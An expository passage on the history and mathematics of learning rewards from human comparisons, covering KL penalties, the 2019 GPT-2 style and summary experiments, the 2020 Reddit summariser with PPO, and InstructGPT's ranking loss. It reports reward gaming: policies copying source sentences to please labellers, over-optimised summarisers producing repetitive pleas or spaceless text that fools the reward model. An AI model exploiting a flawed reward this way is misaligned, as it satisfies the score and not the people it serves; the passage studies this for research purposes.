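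Gibberish remains very unlikely because its original probability is so small. If $\rho$ gives each of 24 nonsense tokens a probability of 1 in 10,000, the whole string has a probability of $10^{-96}$. With $\beta$ = 0.15, the code's starting value for the style tasks, a score of 8 multiplies that by only about $10^{23}$.

Comparisons can't determine a constant added to every score for one prompt, because the comparison loss depends only on differences between scores. The constant doesn't affect $\pi_{\text{opt}}$ either, because it multiplies the exponentiated scores and $Z(x)$ by the same factor.

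A coding error reversed the sign of the reward while the penalty still kept the policy close to natural language, so training pushed the policy toward $\rho\, e^{-r/\beta}$, which favours fluent text with the lowest scores. The team had told labellers to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, so the model soon wrote nothing else, whatever the prompt. The researchers were asleep and found out when the run had finished.

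Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the penalty is more than a patch for a faulty reward. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the scores match human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues interpret $\pi_{\text{opt}}$ as a Bayesian update, with $\rho$ as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence. They acknowledge the objection that someone who wants a summary wants only the best one, but reply that a spread of outputs lets one measure the model's uncertainty, and that a model's single most likely output is often poor. They also concede that their account offers little guidance on choosing settings such as $\beta$.

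*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests that the explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the KL divergence reaches a chosen level. It cites a finding that, at the same KL divergence, the penalty raises the reward model's score but not the true reward.

### Continuations in a chosen style

Ziegler and colleagues first tested the method with a reward they already knew, as Christiano and colleagues had done with robots. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and used its log odds that a text was positive as the true reward. A simulated labeller always picked the continuation with the highest reward. With 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices, a smaller, 124-million-parameter GPT-2 did nearly as well as one trained directly on the true reward.

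Because the researchers knew the true reward, they could also estimate how good the best possible policy would be. They sampled many continuations from the original model and reweighted them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After two million training episodes, the trained policy's reward was still much lower than the optimum for the same KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. The estimate works only at modest KL divergences, because the original model almost never produces the texts that a very different policy would often produce.

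For the human tests, the model read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote 24 more. Labellers hired through Scale AI picked the most "positive and happy" or the most "vividly descriptive" of four continuations, depending on the task. Runs with the same $\beta$ could end at very different distances from the original model, so the code adjusted $\beta$ by at most 2% at a time to hold the KL divergence near a target. The target was 10 nats (units of natural logarithm) for sentiment and 6 for description. At 6 nats, a typical continuation is about 400 times as likely under the trained model as under the original, or 1.28 times per token.

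#### The fixed reward of −1

Continuations that stop mid-sentence are awkward to judge, so the researchers showed labellers only continuations with a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, and cut the text there. The reward model therefore had no human judgements of unfinished text, which the policy would still produce during training. The researchers gave any continuation without a full stop in that range a fixed reward of −1 instead of the model's score. They applied the same rule to summaries, using a newline between tokens 55 and 75.

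According to Hugging Face, the code always generated the full number of tokens, even past an end-of-text token, then shortened the text and scored it. The policy could not end an episode early and could only learn to put a full stop in the right place.

The −1 is an absolute number, unlike the learned scores, so the position of zero matters here. The researchers' normalisation puts −1 one standard deviation below an average continuation from the original model, but it sets the scale across all prompts together, not for each prompt. The comparisons don't prevent every finished continuation of some gloomy passage from scoring −2, in which case leaving out the full stop would score higher.

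#### What 5,000 choices achieved

Labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 human choices per task to the untuned model on 88% of excerpts for sentiment and 86% for description. Each figure comes from 1,024 excerpts, each judged by a majority vote of three labellers. Training on 20,000 choices brought no clear gain, as the model trained on 5,000 won 48% of the time against the model trained on 20,000 for sentiment and 47% for description. Collecting new choices during training made no clear difference either.

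Training on human choices also worked better than training on a ready-made measure of sentiment. Labellers preferred the model trained on 5,000 human choices to the one trained on the Amazon review classifier 77% of the time, which suggests that the classifier is a poor measure of positive sentiment in fiction.

Some of the improvement came from having characters smile. One excerpt ends as three people walk up to a counter in a police station, where a constable is studying some papers. The constable smiles in all three of the trained model's printed continuations.

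The choices were noisy. Two labellers picked the same one of four sentiment continuations only 38% of the time, against 25% by chance, while two of the researchers agreed 62% of the time. The reward model still had to fit everyone's choices with one set of scores. Ziegler and colleagues call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same labellers who trained it. A high win rate shows the model learned what the labellers chose, but they may have chosen for reasons the researchers did not intend.

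### Summaries that copy

For the summary tasks, the model read up to 500 tokens of either a news article from the CNN/Daily Mail collection or a Reddit post, followed by "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read"). It then wrote a summary of up to 75 tokens. The researchers collected 60,000 labels for each of the two sources. As in 2017, they kept collecting labels while the policy trained, and they retrained the reward model 19 times.

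The labellers' verdicts look excellent until one reaches the last two rows:

| Opponent | Trained model preferred, Reddit posts | Trained model preferred, news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained on human-written summaries | 97% | 80% |
| Summaries written by people | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the source | 45% | 40% |

The model easily beat human-written summaries without training on any, but it lost to a rule that copies the opening of the text, because it was mostly copying too. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. The copying was selective. Its summaries started with the post's first three words for 28% of Reddit posts, but for only 0.2% of those that began with a greeting or filler such as "hello" or "okay". However, untuned GPT-2 also skipped such openings, so the reward model may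 have trained the model only to copy.

A sentence copied from an article usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 of the copying model's summaries from each source and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news. For GPT-2 trained on human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. The labellers' instructions also favoured copying. For Reddit posts, the only fault they listed was including information that does not appear in the text, and they did not mention copying. Untuned GPT-2 sometimes copied and was accurate when it did, so training reinforced copying.

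OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the blog post that accompanied the paper, reports that the researchers found the human-written summaries accurate and better at capturing the overall message. A preference for accuracy therefore can't explain why those summaries lost. The researchers concluded that labellers who wanted to work quickly were using a shortcut: "if the summary copies, then select it". Searching for a sentence in the source takes far less time than judging whether a paraphrase is fair.

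Some of the Reddit results may reflect the quality of the summaries, which people wrote for their own posts, often as a joke. One in the paper reads "Emma music gud yes very love magic", and a labeller could reasonably prefer three copied sentences to that. The news summaries are more conventional but still lost 84% of the time, so the shortcut remains the likelier explanation there.

The loss function had worked as intended. It fitted one score to each summary to predict which summary labellers would pick, and copying was a good predictor of their choice. The equation did not include assumptions about the parts of a text, but labellers still had to weigh accuracy, coverage and grammar and report a single choice. Ziegler and colleagues suggest asking people to describe a summary's problems or correct it instead, since two people who disagree about which problem is worse may still agree that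 both are real.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" blames mainly data quality, especially the effect of collecting labels during training. Scale had to return labelled samples within about half an hour, which left little time to check a labeller's work, and the researchers often noticed a drop in quality only after a run had ended. The fresh labels still seemed to help. In the paper's table of human evaluations, the model trained with them won 64% of comparisons for Reddit and 65% for news against a model trained only on choices between the original model's outputs, though the introduction gives 71% for Reddit. As a compromise for later work, the researchers proposed collecting a large batch of labels, training, and then collecting another batch.

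All these comparisons are uncertain, because the team could not afford to repeat runs with human labellers. The Reddit model trained on 60,000 labels beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, which is hard to explain except as noise. Hugging Face later closely matched the original learning curves on the style tasks, but it could not reproduce the copying in summarisation, where its run took almost four days and the model overfitted.

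### A summary reward from ratings

Also in 2019, Böhm, Gao and colleagues learned a reward for news summaries, starting from ratings, in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*. They used an existing set of 2,500 summaries of 500 CNN/Daily Mail articles. Five people had rated each summary from −1 to 1. When Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10, labellers' scores also drifted as the policy improved and the labellers got used to better text. A fixed set of summaries avoids this drift, and averaging five ratings reduces the effect of differences between raters.

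Böhm and colleagues tried two losses on the same data. One trained the reward model to predict each rating. For the other, the Bradley–Terry loss, they turned the ratings into pairs, ten for each article's five summaries. This pairwise loss generally did better, although it ignores the size of the difference between two ratings. With the best network, the learned scores had a rank correlation with human ratings of 0.505 under the pairwise loss and 0.487 under the rating-prediction loss. The usual automatic measure, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. Its correlation with human ratings was at most 0.290.

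They then used the learned reward to train two summarisers. The first builds a summary by copying selected sentences from the article. It received the learned score only after it had selected all its sentences, with a small bonus for using any of the article's first three. Five people rated its summaries of 30 articles at 2.52 out of 3 on average, compared with 2.27 and 1.66 for two earlier systems.

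The second summariser also picked sentences but then rephrased them. After each one, it received a reward equal to the summary's score with the new sentence minus its score without it. If an empty summary scores 0 and the scores after one, two and three sentences are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4, the rewards are 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1, which add up to the finished summary's score of 0.4. This method divides the score for a whole summary into rewards for each sentence, but it requires the reward model to score partial summaries, and the model had trained on complete ones. Böhm and colleagues rewarded the first summariser only at the end because they thought a reward function might be precise only when the summary is complete.

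## Summaries of Reddit posts and the reward at the last token, 2020

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) returned to the Reddit posts that the 2019 model had mostly copied from. Their models resembled GPT-3 and had 1.3 or 6.7 billion parameters, more than the 2019 model. The team also put far more work into the labels, because the 2019 labellers had favoured summaries that the researchers thought were poor.

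### Labels and loss

"Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback" defines a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to someone who will read only the summary. The researchers selected 123,169 posts whose authors had written summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, and trained a model to imitate those summaries. The policy and the reward model both started from this supervised model. Labellers then compared two summaries of the same post. Each summary could come from the current policy, an older model or the post's author.

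The researchers collected labels in large batches instead of while the policy trained. After each batch, they retrained the reward model on all the labels collected so far, then kept it fixed while a policy trained against it. In 2017, agents whose reward model got all its labels at the start sometimes behaved oddly. In Pong, for example, some kept the ball going back and forth. Batches probably worked better in 2020 because a KL penalty, which the 2017 agents lacked, kept the policy near familiar behaviour, and because later batches included summaries from newer policies.

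Collecting labels in batches also gave the researchers time to check them. They wrote detailed instructions, answered questions in a shared chat room and gave labellers regular feedback. On a sample of comparisons, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time (±2 points), while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time (±4 points).

That still leaves a lot of noise. Suppose every pair is equally hard, and each person independently picks the more popular summary with probability $p$. Two people then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.73 when $p$ is 0.84. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a $p$ of 0.84 corresponds to a score gap of about 1.65. Real pairs range from obvious to nearly tied, so this is only a rough guide to how far apart typical scores should be.

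For a post $x$ and two summaries $y_0$ and $y_1$, of which the labeller chose $y_i$, the loss is

$$\mathrm{loss}(r_\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_0, y_1, i) \sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_i) - r_\theta(x, y_{1-i})\big)\Big].$$

The loss is again the comparison loss, with one score for each whole summary, as in the 2019 four-way version. The researchers released 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. After training, they shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries had an average score of zero.

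### A second ancestry for the loss

Stiennon and colleagues attribute their reward-modelling approach to *learning to rank*, the problem of training a search engine to put better results higher. The training data can be people's explicit judgements of results or records of which results users clicked. The loss could also be traced through the 2019 paper to the work on robots and Atari games, but they cite that work separately, as related research that used human feedback to train agents in simulated environments. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, the announcement of the paper, also puts "more traditional RL tasks" last in a list that starts with dialogue and translation.

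The reward model itself is closer to search ranking than to the control work. The model $r_\theta(x, y)$ scores a summary for a post, much as a search engine scores a document for a query. Neither needs a sum over time steps, and both compare only items that share a post or query. The next step, in which a reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy on the learned score, is closer to the control work, because a search engine only ranks documents that already exist.

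A related-work section is also limited evidence of how an idea reached a research team. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote both this paper and the earlier control paper, so the team certainly knew the control work. The 2020 loss is better described as having two sources that share the Bradley–Terry formula.

### One score at the end of an episode

As in 2019, the policy $\pi$ trains on the score minus a KL penalty. The reference model $\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}$ is the supervised summariser (SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning), whereas the 2019 style tasks used the untuned GPT-2. The penalty's strength, $\beta$, is 0.05 in the main runs.

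According to a footnote in the paper, each token is one time step, and an episode ends when the policy produces the end-of-text token. The reward model gives a reward only for the entire summary, and there is no discounting.

The learned score is therefore a terminal reward. The KL penalty still splits into one term per token, so if the summary has $T$ tokens, the reward at token $t$ is

$$R_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi^{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r_\theta(x, y) & \text{if } t = T, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

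For example, given a post about a woman whose boss cut her pay, a policy might write "So she quit" and then the end token. The reward model gives this summary a reward of 1.5, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

| Token | Log-ratio | KL part of the reward | Score | Reward | Reward from here to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.2 | −0.02 | 0 | −0.02 | 1.40 |
| she | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 1.42 |
| quit | 0.5 | −0.05 | 0 | −0.05 | 1.41 |
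| end token | 0.4 | −0.04 | 1.5 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

The log-ratio of 0.5 for "quit" means that the policy gave this word 1.65 times the probability that the supervised model did, which reduces the reward at that word by 0.05. The policy was slightly less likely than the supervised model to write "she", which adds 0.01 to the reward there. The four rewards add up to 1.40, the same as the score minus the penalty for the whole summary, 1.5 − 0.1 × 1.0.

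Because there is no discounting, the total would be the same if the score arrived at any other token. The policy that maximises it is therefore also the best policy in the bandit formulation, which treats the whole summary as a single action. With a discount factor of 0.99, this would no longer hold. The final score would count only 62% as much for the first token of a 48-token summary, and discounting would favour stopping early when scores are good.

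### How PPO uses the score

The training algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy in many small steps. One round goes as follows:

1. The policy writes summaries for a batch of posts, and the program records the probability of each token.
2. The reward model reads each post with its finished summary and outputs one score.
3. The program computes the reward at each token, as in the table.
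4. A second network, the value network, estimates the reward still to come after each partial summary. The program uses these estimates to compute an *advantage* for each token, a measure of how much better things went than expected.
5. PPO makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. After four passes over the batch, it discards the batch and starts again.

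The smaller model trained on 512 summaries at a time for a million episodes, or about 1,950 rounds.

The word "proximal" refers to a limit on each round's changes. Let $w_t$ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote the summary, and let $A_t$ be its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(w_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(w_t, 0.8, 1.2)\, A_t\big),$$

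where "clip" replaces values below 0.8 or above 1.2 with the nearest limit. Once a good token has become 20% more likely, the objective gives no reason to raise it further in that round. The 20% is the setting used by Hugging Face in a second reproduction, which rebuilt the 2020 system in 2024 and kept closely to its settings apart from the learning rate. This limit concerns the policy's last version, while the KL penalty concerns its total distance from the supervised model.

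#### Dividing the credit

In the last column of the table, the reward from each token to the end is about 1.4 for all four tokens. If PPO used those numbers directly, it would push all four up almost equally, much as one answer about a clip pushed every step equally in 2017. The value network lets PPO treat the tokens differently.

Suppose the value network expects 0.6 from the post alone, 0.3 after "So", 0.4 after "So she" and 1.2 after "So she quit". Call the estimate before token $t$ $V_t$, with a value of zero once the episode is over. The surprise at each token is its reward plus the change in the estimate:

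$$\delta_t = R_t + V_{t+1} - V_t.$$

| Token | Expected before | Expected after | Surprise | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.32 | 0.68 |
| she | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| quit | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| end token | 1.2 | 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

"So" is a weak opening and lowers the expectation, while "quit" states the main event and raises it a lot. The surprises add up to 0.80, which is the summary's reward of 1.40 minus the 0.60 that the network predicted from the post. In 2019, Böhm and colleagues used a similar subtraction to divide a summary's score into sentence rewards, but their reward model had to score unfinished summaries, whereas this one scores only the finished summary.

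The advantage adds up the surprises from a token onwards, multiplying each by $\lambda = 0.95$ for every step of distance:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

If $\lambda$ were 0, only a token's own surprise would count, and "So" would have an advantage of −0.32. At 0.95, later surprises raise it to 0.68. Hugging Face also shifts and rescales the advantages within each batch, so a token's result depends on how it compares with the others. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.95 is a compromise between relying on the value network's estimates, which may be wrong, and relying on the final score, which the reward model actually gave the finished summary. In a 40-token summary, a surprise at the last token adds only 14% of its size to the first token's advantage, so the advantages of early tokens in a real summary depend heavily on the value network.

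The value network has to learn all this from final scores, because no labeller ever judged a fragment such as "So she". It can learn that "So" is a weak opening only if many summaries that begin that way score badly, just as the 2017 reward model could separate good steps from bad ones only because similar steps appeared in many clips. But PPO can generate and score as many new summaries as the available compute allows, without more human labels.

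#### A network of its own

In 2019 the policy and the value function shared one network. Stiennon and colleagues separated them because the value function's early updates could partly destroy what the policy had learned in pretraining. Separate networks did clearly better in their comparison, though they need more memory. PPO training then involved four networks, since it also needs the reward model and the fixed supervised model.

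A separate value network can also start from the weights of the reward model. This is sensible because the reward model has already been trained to predict which finished summaries people prefer. Its outputs aren't yet good estimates for unfinished summaries, since the reward-model loss uses only the output at the end token. In one example from Hugging Face, a reward model's output is −4.87 at the first token of a summary, 0.24 at the final question mark and 0.65 at the end token. The outputs before the end token were nearly always negative for every policy and reward model in the study. PPO then trains the value network to predict the episode's return at every token, and Hugging Face describes the result as effectively a reward model for each token. Other researchers have since interpreted reward models themselves as value functions.

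### The end token

The score comes from the end token, so every summary needs one. Hugging Face found that the original model's summaries, like the human-written ones, always ended with this token and stayed under 48 tokens. Its researchers suspect that the 2020 code kept the 2019 method of generating a fixed number of tokens, and gave a score of −1 to any text without an end token. They did the same in their own version, generating 53 tokens because their tokenizer splits text differently.

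As in 2019, a finished text can score below the fixed −1 given to unfinished text. For one post in the reproduction, the largest reward model gave the human-written summary −1.7 and a supervised model's summary −3.4. In practice the trained policies did finish, and PPO's summary of the same post scored 2.9, so by then leaving a summary unfinished would have lowered its reward.

The end token can also disappear through a mistake in preparing the data. Texts in a batch need equal lengths, so programs pad the short ones, and many use the end token as padding. The training code ignores padding, so it ignores the real end token too, and the supervised model never learns to stop. Hugging Face avoided this by using a separate padding token.

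### What the labellers preferred

Labellers compared each model's summaries with those people had written for their own posts. They preferred the summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback 61% of the time, but those from a supervised model ten times its size only 43% of the time. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback did better than both, so increasing the model's size added to the benefit of human feedback.

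The feedback models won partly because they wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of a post. Stiennon and colleagues used a statistical model of the labellers' choices to estimate the win rates at equal length. These were about 5 percentage points lower, which left the larger feedback model at around 65%. Length explained about a third of that model's lead over the supervised model of the same size.

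Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. Training on feedback improved all four ratings, and coverage improved the most. The larger feedback model got a perfect overall rating for 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the human-written summaries.

These results have the weakness that Ziegler and colleagues had warned about in 2019. The evaluators seem to have come from the same pool as the labellers who supplied the training data, and a model trained on those labellers' choices ought to please them more than one that wasn't. The supervised model learned to write like Reddit users and did about as well as they did, or slightly worse. The labellers' agreement with the researchers makes it less likely that they used a shortcut such as "pick the one that copies", but the researchers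 had trained them to agree.

The news results are a somewhat harder test. Without further training, the larger feedback model summarised CNN/Daily Mail articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on summaries from that dataset, and its summaries were much shorter. People still judged the results, but the model must have learned more than what makes a good summary of a Reddit post.

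It is harder to tell which change produced the improvement over 2019. The models were bigger, the labels were better, the policy started from a supervised summariser, and the value function had its own network. Only some of these changes were tested separately. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8, so size was probably a substantial part of the improvement. Careful labels were not compared with careless ones in a similar test.

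### Tests of the reward model

The researchers also tested which changes to a summary affect its score. They had labellers make small edits that improved a summary, then checked whether the reward model preferred the edited version. They also swapped the roles of the people in human-written summaries, for example, changing "she left him" to "he left her".

| Test | 1.3-billion reward model | 6.7-billion reward model | People |
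|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers the improved summary | 79.4% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Prefers the original to the one with swapped roles | 92.9% | 97.2% | not given |
| Agrees with a labeller about news summaries | 62.4% | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| Prefers the improved summary when it is shorter | not given | 62.6% | 76.4% |

The swapped roles are good evidence for scoring the whole text at once, since both versions contain nearly the same words. The last row shows a bias towards length. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the larger reward model preferred the improved version much less often than people did.

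Such errors matter more when a policy is trained to maximise the reward. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier reward model, with KL penalties ranging from strong to very weak, and asked labellers to judge the results. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but with more, the predicted preference kept rising while the labellers' real preference fell. Many of the published samples from an over-optimised policy end in nearly the same angry plea for someone to change a policy or a behaviour, often with "pls halp". Presumably the reward model had seen nothing like this in training, so labellers had never had a chance to reject it.

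The same thing happened to Hugging Face by accident. Two runs of its smallest model, which has a billion parameters, ended about 50 and 85 nats from the supervised model. With $\beta$ at 0.05, the penalty for a distance of 85 nats is 4.25 points of reward, and the policy had found summaries with scores high enough to offset it. One of them begins "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedme" and continues without spaces. GPT-3.5, the judge in this study, preferred these runs' summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time, though their total reward was higher than that of the other runs. PPO had increased the reward as intended, but the reward model's scores were wrong. With the same training method, summaries from the best of the largest models were preferred nearly 80% of the time.

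According to Lambert, the most popular way to limit over-optimisation in RLHF as of 2026 is still to penalise the KL distance from a reference policy.

### Whether the detour through one score was necessary

Readers who discussed the paper online in 2020 pointed out that it combines two nearly unrelated ideas. The first is to learn a score from people's comparisons, which is ordinary supervised learning. The second is to train a language model to maximise a score for a whole text. This needs reinforcement learning but not people, since the score could come from anywhere. A good final summary doesn't show how much each idea contributed.

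The learned score was useful even without reinforcement learning. A model can write many summaries and keep the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-$N$ sampling. When the researchers chose summaries this way, they got better ones with the learned score than with ROUGE, which stopped helping sooner. After reinforcement learning, the policy needs to write only one summary, but training the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days.

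A more basic objection was that the method discards information and then has to recover it. If a model writes "Paris, the capital of Canada", a reader can point to the wrong word. The reader wants "Canada" to be less probable in that place, and language models already train on the probabilities of single tokens. Under the 2020 method, the reader instead rejects the whole text, a reward model learns to predict the rejection, and a value network has to estimate which token caused it. The alternative would be to let people mark good and bad tokens and train directly on those marks.

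One reply was that the proposal still needs something to turn people's marks into a training signal for text they haven't seen, and that it amounts to the same system with a horizon of one step. The horizon is how many steps ahead the algorithm looks for the consequences of a token. But shortening the horizon without adding rewards would ruin the 2020 system. In the example above, the first three tokens would train only on −0.02, 0.01 and −0.05, which are KL terms and don't measure the quality of the summary. The end token would get all the credit for that quality. A one-step horizon makes sense only with intermediate rewards, as both sides of the discussion came to agree.

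Labelling individual tokens would work much better for invented facts than for missing ones. If a summary leaves out that the woman quit, no token in it is wrong, so a reader can object only to the summary as a whole. In 2020, feedback improved coverage more than any other quality, so much of the overall improvement probably came from judgements that would be hard to attach to any single word.

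## Instruction-following assistants, 2021 onwards

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that summaries made up only about 4% of customers' requests to early versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT. Nearly half the requests were for open-ended writing, and the rest included brainstorming, questions and text to rewrite. One reward model now had to score responses to all of these requests.

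The method followed the 2020 work on summaries. A team of about 40 contractors wrote example replies, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate these replies on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked replies to 33,000 prompts, and the reward model was trained on their rankings. Finally, PPO trained the policy on 31,000 prompts that needed no human labels.

### Four to nine replies at a time

The 2020 labellers compared two summaries at a time. Ouyang and colleagues asked their labellers to rank between four and nine replies to the same prompt, to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of $K$ replies contains $\binom{K}{2} = K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 pairs for four replies and 36 for nine. The 33,000 prompts therefore gave roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, compared with about 65,000 in the released data from 2020.

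When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. In a ranking of nine, every reply appears in eight pairs. Shuffling scatters those pairs through training, so the network updates its weights on the same reply eight separate times in one pass over the dataset. These reward models tended to overfit after just one pass over the replies.

The pairs also contain less information than the same number of independent choices could. If a labeller ranks A above B and B above C, then A is above C, so the third pair adds nothing. Nine replies have 362,880 possible orders, so a ranking of them carries at most 18.5 bits, whereas 36 independent choices could carry 36 bits.

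The solution was to treat all the pairs from one prompt as a single element of a training batch. The network reads each reply once, the loss covers every pair, and the weights change once. For one prompt, the loss is

$$\mathrm{loss}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(y_w,\, y_l)} \log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x, y_w) - r_\theta(x, y_l)\big),$$

where the sum runs over the prompt's pairs and $y_w$ is the higher-ranked reply in each. (The paper writes an average over the dataset in place of the sum.) Each term is the ordinary comparison loss. The factor in front gives every prompt the same weight. Without it, a prompt with nine replies would count six times as much as a prompt with four.

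With this change the reward model stopped overfitting and predicted unseen comparisons much better. Training also took less compute, because the network processes each of the nine replies once. Processing the 36 pairs separately would take 72 passes, two for each pair.

### Choosing one, ranking all or splitting the ranking

Suppose four replies, A to D, have scores of 1, 0, 0 and −1, and a labeller ranks them in alphabetical order. The four-way softmax that Ziegler and colleagues applied in 2019 would use only the fact that A came first.

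The *Plackett–Luce model* uses the whole ranking. It extends Bradley–Terry by treating a ranking as a series of choices: the labeller picks the best of the four, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. If $y_{(1)}, \dots, y_{(K)}$ are the replies from best to worst, the probability of the ranking is

$$P = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,\, y_{(k)})}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,\, y_{(j)})}}.$$

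The first factor is the 2019 softmax, and with two replies the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. InstructGPT's loss also uses the whole ranking but splits it into six pairs. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes each score up (positive) or down (negative).

| Reply | Score | Best of four | Full ranking | Six pairs, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.11 |
| B | 0 | −0.20 | 0.38 | 0.08 |
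| C | 0 | −0.20 | −0.35 | −0.08 |
| D | −1 | −0.07 | −0.50 | −0.11 |

The softmax pushes B and C down equally, although the labeller preferred B to C, while the other two losses separate them. The numbers in the last column are smaller only because the loss averages over six pairs. B's 0.08 combines one defeat by A with two wins, which partly cancel it. If the pairs were shuffled, the network would make those three adjustments at different times.

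Plackett–Luce gives the labeller's full ranking a probability of 0.53 × 0.42 × 0.73 = 0.165, while multiplying the six pairwise probabilities gives 0.126. The pairwise product is lower because it treats the pairs as independent, so some of the probability goes to contradictory answers that a person ranking four replies can't give, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

Splitting a ranking into pairs is therefore an approximation, but Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove that it still leads to the right answer. They assume that labellers follow the Plackett–Luce model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features of the prompt and reply. Given $n$ rankings, both methods estimate the weights with an error of at most a constant times

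$$\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Four times as many rankings therefore halve the bound. With a large number of rankings, however, the estimate from the full ranking has a lower variance, so it gets more out of the same labels.

It is unclear how much InstructGPT lost by splitting its rankings into pairs. The proof holds the features fixed, as if only the reward model's last layer were trained, but InstructGPT's training could change the features too. The proof also doesn't cover overfitting, which was the practical problem in 2022. Finally, it assumes that rankings follow the Plackett–Luce model, which isn't true of a labeller who chooses the best reply carefully but orders the middle ones hastily.

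Zhu and colleagues also show that a good estimate of the weights does not guarantee a good policy. Their bound measures error only along the differences that appear in the compared replies, so it allows large errors for kinds of reply that labellers rarely saw. A policy that always picks the reply with the highest estimated score may pick such a reply. For any number of comparisons, there are cases where this policy's expected reward is at least 0.1 below the best possible. A *pessimistic* policy, which marks down replies that the data covers poorly, avoids this, and its shortfall shrinks at the same rate as the bound above. Zhu and colleagues suggest a penalty during policy training, like the one in InstructGPT, as one way to add pessimism.

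The result also extends to episodes with many steps. The bound keeps the same form but uses the features summed over all the steps instead of the features of a single reply. The reward model is the same as the one for the 2017 clips, except that a simpler function replaces the neural network. It depends on the same assumption that people choose according to total reward.

### One action, many tokens

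Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT's setting as a "bandit environment", which presents a customer's prompt, receives a reply, returns a reward and ends the episode. But they also apply a KL penalty at every token, which seems to require an episode with many steps.

Both descriptions are correct, because the training program, not the environment, computes the penalty from the policy's token probabilities. The policy generates its reply one token at a time, even if the environment receives only the finished reply. As in the 2019 and 2020 systems, the per-token penalties add up to the penalty for the whole reply that appears in the paper's objective, so the best policy is the same under either description.

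Penalising each token separately shows PPO which tokens moved away from the supervised model. With a single penalty for the whole reply, PPO would have to rely on the value function to estimate each token's contribution. As in 2020, PPO receives the learned score as a terminal reward and uses the value function to estimate the remaining reward after each token, whereas a pure bandit would need only one estimate per prompt. The term "bandit" therefore fits how InstructGPT scores a reply, but PPO optimises that score over many steps.

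Reinforcement learning had made InstructGPT worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. The final version added one more term to the training objective, which raised the probability of ordinary pretraining text. This greatly reduced the declines, and labellers liked the replies about as much as those from the version without the term.

### How well the scores predicted people

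InstructGPT's policies had 1.3, 6 or 175 billion parameters, but its reward model always had 6 billion, which saved computing time. The researchers also found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made the larger model a worse starting point for the value function.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022) tested whether the reward model had learned more than the tastes of particular people. It split the labellers into five groups and trained models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of labellers who had supplied training data with 72.4% accuracy (±0.4 points), and those of the remaining group with 69.6% accuracy (±0.9 points). Most of what the models had learned therefore applied to other labellers, though all the labellers came from the same small, screened team.

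The labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, but this was probably not the limit on the reward model's accuracy. That rate, almost the same as the researchers' in 2020, corresponds to each person choosing the more popular option about 84% of the time. A model that always identified the more popular reply would therefore match a labeller's choice about 84% of the time. This ceiling is rough, but it suggests that the reward model could still have improved a good deal.

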